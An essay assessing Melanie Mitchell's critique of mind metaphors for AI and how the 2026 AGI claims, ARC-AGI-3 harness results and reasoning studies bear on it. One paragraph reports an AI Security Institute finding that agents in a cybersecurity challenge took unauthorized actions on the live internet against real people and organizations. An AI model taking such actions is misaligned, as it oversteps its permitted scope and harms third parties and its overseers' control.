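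This is a good argument against using exam scores as evidence of AGI, but a weaker one against the concept of AGI. The test in OpenAI's charter is whether systems outperform people at most valuable work, and one could answer that without deciding whether they have minds. The metaphor adds an expectation that a system's abilities will go together as they do in people. Mitchell uses the current term "jagged intelligence" for systems that break this expectation by doing very well on some problems and failing on similar ones.

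### Textbooks, companions and rogue agents

Mitchell's clearest example of the metaphors' practical consequences is copyright. As Brake recounts in *The Metaphor is the Message*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Times that if everything is copyright, "I shouldn't be reading textbooks and learning." Mitchell answers that nobody could defend AI training with this argument if they thought of Google's Gemini as a library. In a book review for the TLS (2025), she explains that a library hosting illegally copied books infringes copyright, but a mind reading a book does not.

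Mitchell is right that Nadella's argument depends on the model learning as a human reader does, but his conclusion may hold without that assumption. In lawsuits over the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, plaintiffs called the programs "sophisticated collage tools" that store compressed copies of their training data, a description close to the blurry JPEG metaphor. Others replied that the models store no such copies, and compared training to an art inspector taking every possible measurement of a picture. If that comparison is right, training could be lawful even if the model learns nothing in the human sense. A court that rejected Nadella's textbook comparison would still have to determine what the model stores.

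Her next example is people who treat chatbots as friends, therapists and romantic partners. Mitchell writes that a system people understood as a library could not play those roles. But she also blames chatbots' fluent language and use of "I," and even ELIZA's templates made some users feel understood. Changing how chatbots talk might therefore affect these relationships more than changing the metaphor would.

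Finally, the metaphors matter for regulation. If AI is a tool, Mitchell writes, governments might regulate its uses as they do new medical devices or car designs. If it is an agent that has a humanlike drive for power and may go "rogue," they will want stronger measures, such as limits on the computing power used for training.

This contrast conflates whether a system has motives with whether it stays within its instructions. The security expert Bruce Schneier describes a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet against real people or organizations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. A regulator can demand better containment based on these results without knowing whether Mythos 5 had motives.

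### Do metaphors change people's judgments?

Mitchell's argument depends on metaphors having real effects, and experiments support this only in part. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus." Most people in both groups preferred law and order, but the majority was smaller among those who read "virus," who gave more support to policies modeled on public health.

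*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 470 Americans. The researchers randomly assigned them to watch a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions, or to watch no video. Participants then rated how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion group gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. Its ratings were higher for emotional capacities (2.15 against 1.62) and cognitive ones (5.00 against 4.47), but not for bodily ones such as feeling tired. The effect remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, and it appeared again in a new sample of 604 people nine months later.

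The videos had much less effect on what people did. In the second study, participants answered factual questions with help from a fictitious LLM, and every group agreed with it about three-quarters of the time. Those who had seen the machine video accepted somewhat fewer self-contradictory answers, 57% compared with 62% across all groups. In the first study, viewers of the tool video trusted LLM output more than viewers of the companion video did, so describing an LLM as a tool rather than a companion doesn't always make people more careful.

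In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had participants read seven or eight pages about LLMs or recommendation systems, in versions that differed only in wording. In one passage, for example, one version said that nobody understands "how they think and make the decisions they do," and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them." The researchers measured opinions before and after the reading on thirteen outcomes, including responsibility for harm, loss of control and the replacement of workers. When they pooled the two technologies, the evidence favored little or no effect of the wording on twelve outcomes and was inconclusive on one. Another 97 people read articles about AI catastrophes and came away with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, so a single reading can change opinions.

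The two results are consistent if claims about AI matter more than the verbs used to describe it. Chen's companion video told people that LLMs could be social partners with intentions, whereas Hou and colleagues kept the content the same across versions. Their result is evidence against the idea that removing words like "think" would improve public understanding. It doesn't test Mitchell's complaint about the field's name, because both versions called the technology AI. It also can't show the effect of years of exposure, because participants read for only an hour.

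Surveys cover a longer period but can't establish causation. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng (2025) collected more than 12,000 responses from Americans over a year and found 20 dominant metaphors. Perceptions of AI as humanlike rose by 34% in that time. These perceptions and the metaphors together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. But people may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it.

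### The library and the duck

The alternative Mitchell discusses most is to see LLMs as cultural technologies. The idea comes from the psychologist Alison Gopnik, and her co-author Cosma Shalizi calls it "Gopnikism." Shalizi (2025) defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas pass from mind to mind, as writing and printing did.

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, add markets and bureaucracies to the comparison. A market price summarizes what many buyers and sellers know, so a buyer can act on it without understanding how anyone makes the product, though the summary loses information. They argue that an LLM does something similar for text. A person who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers. They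 say we picture an agent because large social systems are hard to think about and stories have always used characters, such as Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit, to convey information.

Farrell and colleagues don't mean to make AI sound unimportant by comparing it to print, which helped to bring about the French Revolution. But they deny that LLMs are intelligent agents, which perceive and act on a changing world, revise their models of it and invent new goals. They accept that a machine could do all this one day.

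Mitchell sets this view against Christopher Summerfield's in her TLS review of his book *These Strange New Minds*. Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist, says we can learn what a spider is by seeing one in its web or by learning from text that "spider" goes with "web." LLMs trained only on text can learn only in the second way, so he thinks their thinking must differ from ours, but he sees no good reason to deny that it is thinking. He also says that each major model *knows* vastly more than any living person. His rule is the Duck Test: if something swims and quacks like a duck, it probably is one.

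Mitchell replies that it would be strange to say that the Library of Congress "knows" more than anyone alive. She adds that ELIZA shows how readily people credit a fluent program with understanding. Today's LLMs arguably have no sense of self, motivations, feelings or memory of their own experiences. She also objects that Summerfield lumps together people who doubt that today's LLMs have minds and people who think no machine could ever have one.

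The library comparison is weaker than it sounds, because an LLM can use one text to answer a question about another, which a library can't do. ELIZA fooled people in casual conversation, but a few probing questions would have exposed it, so it is a reason to run the Duck Test carefully rather than to abandon it. The attributes on Mitchell's list matter more for having a mind than for knowing things, since knowing the boiling point of water, for example, doesn't require feelings. Her older evidence about rewording is a better reply to Summerfield, because a system that answers a question correctly in one wording and wrongly in another doesn't quite know the answer.

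### Agents and aliens

AI agents are the hardest case for the cultural-technology view. An agent is a program in which an LLM chooses an action, carries it out with software tools and uses the result to choose the next. By 2026 agents could do days' worth of a programmer's work unattended, something no library can do. Mitchell writes in The Yale Review that the rise of agents, often sold as "personal assistants," has "only solidified the metaphor" of an individual mind. That treats agents as a matter of presentation and overlooks how much they can now do.

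The work of Farrell and colleagues contains a better reply. A tax office also acts, for years, and nobody concludes that it has a mind. People talk about states and markets as if they were agents, and the law grants companies a kind of personhood. But a tax office acts through its employees, who perceive and revise on its behalf. An AI agent that reads an error message and rewrites its code does some of that work itself.

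An AI model still gets its goal from somebody else, and defenders of the view that AI is a cultural technology now emphasize motivation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi argue that people misclassify large models when they see them as early versions of "self-motivated agents." They may well be right, but a machine could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI without any motives of its own. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) adopts the cultural-technology view and still describes the model as "a new actor" in the culture it summarizes. That description seems to fit AI in 2026 better than the library metaphor does.

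Mitchell uses a metaphor of mind herself. Her keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, had the phrase "alien intelligences" in its title, in quotation marks. In the abstract, NeurIPS's *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, she attributed the phrase to "some researchers." In her newsletter post *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she credits the psychologist Michael Frank with applying the idea to children. She used the metaphor to recommend the methods that psychologists use on babies and animals, whose abilities they can't take for granted.

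One of her examples is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof. In 1904 official investigators declared his abilities genuine. By 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had shown that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans was stopping in response to tiny changes in the questioner's expression. Pfungst's method doesn't require deciding first whether horses think, and it would work equally well on a program.

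The "alien" metaphor does less harm than other metaphors of mind, because nobody expects an alien with one human ability to have the others. But it still presents an LLM as an individual, which conflicts with the view that LLMs are a cultural technology, and Mitchell has not explained how the two fit together. In The Yale Review, she includes herself among the researchers who are "still struggling" to find insightful metaphors.

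## Did the AGI declarations of 2026 meet her objections?

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this was a claim about history and that OpenAI did not officially declare it had built AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, Brockman thought people would one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. He went further in an interview, saying "For me personally, I do think we're there." The chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, Jensen Huang, then said that "AGI has arrived." Days before the launch, Sam Altman had called AGI a poorly defined term.

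The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test. Mitchell's 2024 objection therefore applies in full to both, because nobody can check a claim without knowing what would make it false.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford also argued, in 2023, that AGI was already here, and Agüera y Arcas defended that view again in an interview with Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He treats generality as separate from level of intelligence, so he counts the first LLMs as general even though they were barely articulate, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. He suggests that language is "AGI-complete," meaning that a machine that masters it gains much broader abilities, because predicting the next word takes a lot of knowledge about the world. In people, brain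 damage can take away speech and leave mathematics intact, but he says that LLMs have no such clean separation between language and reasoning.

Agüera y Arcas at least says what he means by AGI. But his standard is easy to meet, because it depends on the range of things people can ask a model to do, not how well it does them. GPT-4 met this standard even though it proposed resting a full glass of water on a marshmallow. Two researchers from the community that popularized the term "AGI" want more. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and finds it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark.

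Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks also argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI has reached general intelligence. They responded to an objection Mitchell has often raised, that intelligence needs a body. They wrote that people would call an alien intelligent if it communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. A critic quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* called this reply "quite poor" and thought it unfair to accuse the other side of bias toward humans.

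Hawking is weak evidence against Mitchell because he grew up with a working body. His case shows that a person can stay intelligent after losing movement, but her point is about how intelligence develops. The success of LLMs is better evidence against her. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (July 2026), she said that she "never would've dreamed" that training models on huge amounts of human language and images could take AI this far.

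### Astra's scores

The AGI Society, which runs an academic conference and journal on AGI, found no generally accepted test for it. The society therefore compared Astra's results with many proposed tests, from the Turing test to a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus and Brundage would count success on eight of the tasks as strong evidence of generality. For the Turing test, the society had to use results from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the other abilities.

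OpenAI had published many benchmark scores for Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics), 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (computer use) and 41.4% on AutomationBench. But it reported no result on GDPval, its own test of professional work, according to EconoTimes (2026). That left open whether Astra meets the economic definition in OpenAI's charter.

The most quoted score came from ARC-AGI-3, the latest successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. It consists of small two-dimensional games without instructions, so a player has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls, among other things, its access to its earlier work.

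In ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserved Astra's private reasoning from one request to the next and condensed the record when it grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why this matters, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

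Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, notes that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none," 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. But her title goes too far. The adapter gave Astra its own earlier thoughts and no hints about the games, and a human player also remembers what they were thinking a move ago. Astra's 99.9% in the adapter therefore seems the fairer figure for comparing it with people, but it is the wrong one for comparing it with other models. Constantin is right that a widely shared contrast between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

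ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public to find out how many actions people need. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to need much more exploration than people even when it won. ARC Prize was still "not claiming that it is AGI," because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with an adapter.

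### The evidence Mitchell asks for

Mitchell does not seem to have commented publicly on Astra. The publication list on Mitchell's website in mid-October included nothing about it. But she had already described the evidence she would want, in her 2025 keynote and in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. She proposes six principles, mostly taken from research on babies and animals:

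1. Be aware of your tendency to see human qualities in other things. A monkey that seems to smile is terrified.
2. Doubt every hypothesis, including your own, and design control experiments. In 2007, psychologists reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. Another group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced only in the helping scene, and found that babies reached for whichever puppet appeared with the bouncing. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.
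3. Vary the test items. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave GPT models letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. People did about as well as on the normal puzzles, and the models did much worse.
4. Be curious about how a system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyze failures, and publish negative results.

The fifth principle can count for or against a machine. A student who has memorized a textbook solution performs well without understanding the method. But young babies don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know it still exists. Later psychologists thought that babies may know this but forget to search or lack the coordination to do so.

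By these standards, ARC Prize's evaluation was good. Its use of two harnesses served as a control experiment, which showed that a poor score can come from lost memory, much as with the baby and the toy. ARC Prize also examined Astra's notes, which tracked objects, rules and plans in a dense shorthand the model had invented. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "extraordinarily" vindicating, because he had campaigned for years for AI that builds symbolic models of the world. He added that the key question was how robust the ability is. Testing Astra on altered versions of games it had already won would help to answer that question.

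Mitchell also argues that success on every separate task would not show that a machine can do a job. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, she recalled Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast that AI would outdo radiologists within five years and that nobody should therefore train as one. AI systems have since beaten doctors on medical imaging benchmarks, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Doing a job requires seeing how its tasks relate and adapting when something unexpected happens. Meeting this objection would require putting Astra in a job for months and comparing it with the people who normally do the work.

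### Right answers from the wrong rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Mitchell's group gave all 480 ConceptARC puzzles to three reasoning models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4). Each model had to produce the output grid and state the rule behind it. The team judged whether the rule captured the intended idea, fit the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong. Four annotators independently classified a sample of 192 rules, and pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

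With the grids written as digits, o3 solved 77% of the puzzles on its first try, Gemini 66% and Claude 60%. People, who saw pictures, solved 73% on their first try. So o3 had overtaken people on a test where GPT-4 had solved a third of the puzzles two years earlier.

The models' stated rules were less impressive. In one puzzle, the solver must remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that encodes each color, and removing the first two. This rule fit the examples but produced the wrong grid, and the color codes it used are arbitrary. About 27% of o3's and Gemini's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 19% of Claude's and 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave for correct answers.

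Some of these rules are also understandable, since the models saw digits and it isn't foolish to look for numerical patterns in them. Nobody has tested whether people would do the same. The researchers reply that others had used high scores on the same tasks, also presented as digits, as evidence of humanlike abstraction, and the rules do undermine that inference.

With pictures, the scores instead understated how well the models understood the puzzles. No model solved more than 29% of them, and in most settings they solved less than 7%. But o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles while solving 29%, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% while solving 6%. They often understood the puzzle but failed to work out the size of the grid.

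In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training puzzles of the original ARC. They argue that a model that has really learned a rule should be able to use it in several ways. So they asked each model to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from faulty ones, invent a new example, repair a broken one, and work backward from an output to a possible input. The three models named above solved 84–89% of the puzzles in the usual format. Each of the five models in the study passed all five extra tests on only 21–58% of the puzzles, and on 1–8% of 50 new puzzles that the models could not have seen before.

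Beger and colleagues acknowledge that part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model with a 90% chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all five only 59% of the time. They also retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every test. Over ten more rounds with fresh examples, it failed at least once on 15 of them, which is good evidence of inconsistency in a 2026 model.

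The 1–8% is harder to interpret because there is no human score to compare it with. The team kept a new puzzle if at least one of two or three colleagues could solve it in the usual format, and did not formally study how people do on the five extra tests. Most models also ran at low reasoning effort. The study did not include Astra, so it is a reason to test Astra this way but doesn't predict how Astra would do.

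### Mitchell's own statements

Mitchell has criticized AI researchers for their failed forecasts, so it is fair to check her own statements against the events of 2026.

| Statement | Date | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can't transfer their brilliance to another domain | 2021 | Overtaken |
| "AGI" has no agreed definition | March 2024 | Borne out |
| A machine won't have "seamless" access to its own software | March 2024 | Too vague to score |
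| Physical intelligence will likely elude robots "for some time" | March 2024 | Too vague to score |
| Benchmarks rarely predict real-world ability | June 2026 | Borne out for radiology, overtaken for mathematics |
| Success in mathematics may not spread, just as success in chess didn't | July 2026 | Overtaken for abilities, too early to score for jobs |

The 2021 remark was true of the program it was about, which had mastered an Atari game but had to relearn it if someone moved the paddle slightly. When Quanta Magazine's interviewer reminded her of it, Mitchell replied that LLMs train on everything, so "in some sense, they don't have to transfer anything." This is a reasonable answer for mathematics, where textbooks cover most of what is known. It works less well for ARC-AGI-3, whose designers built the games to be unfamiliar.

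Mitchell was clearly right about definitions. OpenAI's president and its chief executive publicly disagreed about whether the term was clear enough to use. ARC Prize has another definition of AGI: the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

Her claim about self-improvement depends on the word "seamless." It is supported by the fact that an LLM's abilities are spread over billions of numbers that nobody, including the model, can edit the way a programmer edits code. But a model can speed up AI research without editing its own numbers. By 2026 AI agents were writing much of the code at the companies that build them, and an agent can help train a better successor. Mitchell takes the possibility seriously. She told Quanta Magazine that her son, a doctoral student in machine learning, is nervous that AI will soon do all the research in his field, and that she might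 feel the same at his age.

The column's remark about robots doesn't specify a skill or a date. The case for Astra rested on text, software and on-screen games, so it isn't evidence about physical skills. Driving is a physical skill, and the AGI Society lists research comparing the crash rates of Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers. But Mitchell never said whether a car would count as a robot.

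She made the claim about benchmarks in an essay in The Yale Review, and much of her evidence was old by the time the essay appeared. She repeats two examples from her 2023 column, GPT-4's coding results and the tumor classifier, and adds a study of arithmetic problems by Apple researchers. One problem, about picking kiwis, mentions that five were smaller than average. This doesn't affect the total, but models did substantially worse when the researchers added such details. None of this shows how the models of June 2026 behaved. The results for GPT-5.4 support her claim better, and they came out three months after her essay.

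In mathematics, benchmark scores were a good guide to whether models could solve open problems. Models that did well on hard test problems went on to solve open ones, including Erdős's unit distance problem. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI announced that a stronger internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalized and verified the proof. The AGI Society warns against crediting one system with what several did together. This warning applies to claims about Astra, but not to whether benchmark scores were a good guide.

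In the Yale Review essay, Mitchell also criticizes two forecasts that can't be checked yet. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models might be 6–12 months away from doing everything that software engineers do. Altman has said that AI will replace 40% of human jobs by 2030. Mitchell objects that these forecasts rely on benchmarks and treat jobs as bundles of tasks. Both points help explain Hinton's mistake about radiologists. They are less decisive for programming, because an agent can run its code, see whether it works and try again, which nobody can do with a diagnosis.

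Steven Strogatz, the mathematician who hosts the Quanta Magazine podcast, suggested to Mitchell that people might soon have no role in pure mathematics. She asked whether that would mean that machines were about to take over everything, or whether it would be like Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not lead to success in other fields. The comparison fails in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI credits with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, also finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and beat a challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game that came out after the model's training data ended.

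Mitchell also doubted that solving all of Erdős's problems would mean that "the average person has to fear for their job," and pointed out that even physics has many questions that nobody has formulated well and that no proof could settle. Marcus similarly suspected that Astra would do best where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* offers some evidence on ordinary office work. Astra completed 72.6% of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while Sol completed 65.7%, at roughly 75 minutes per task.
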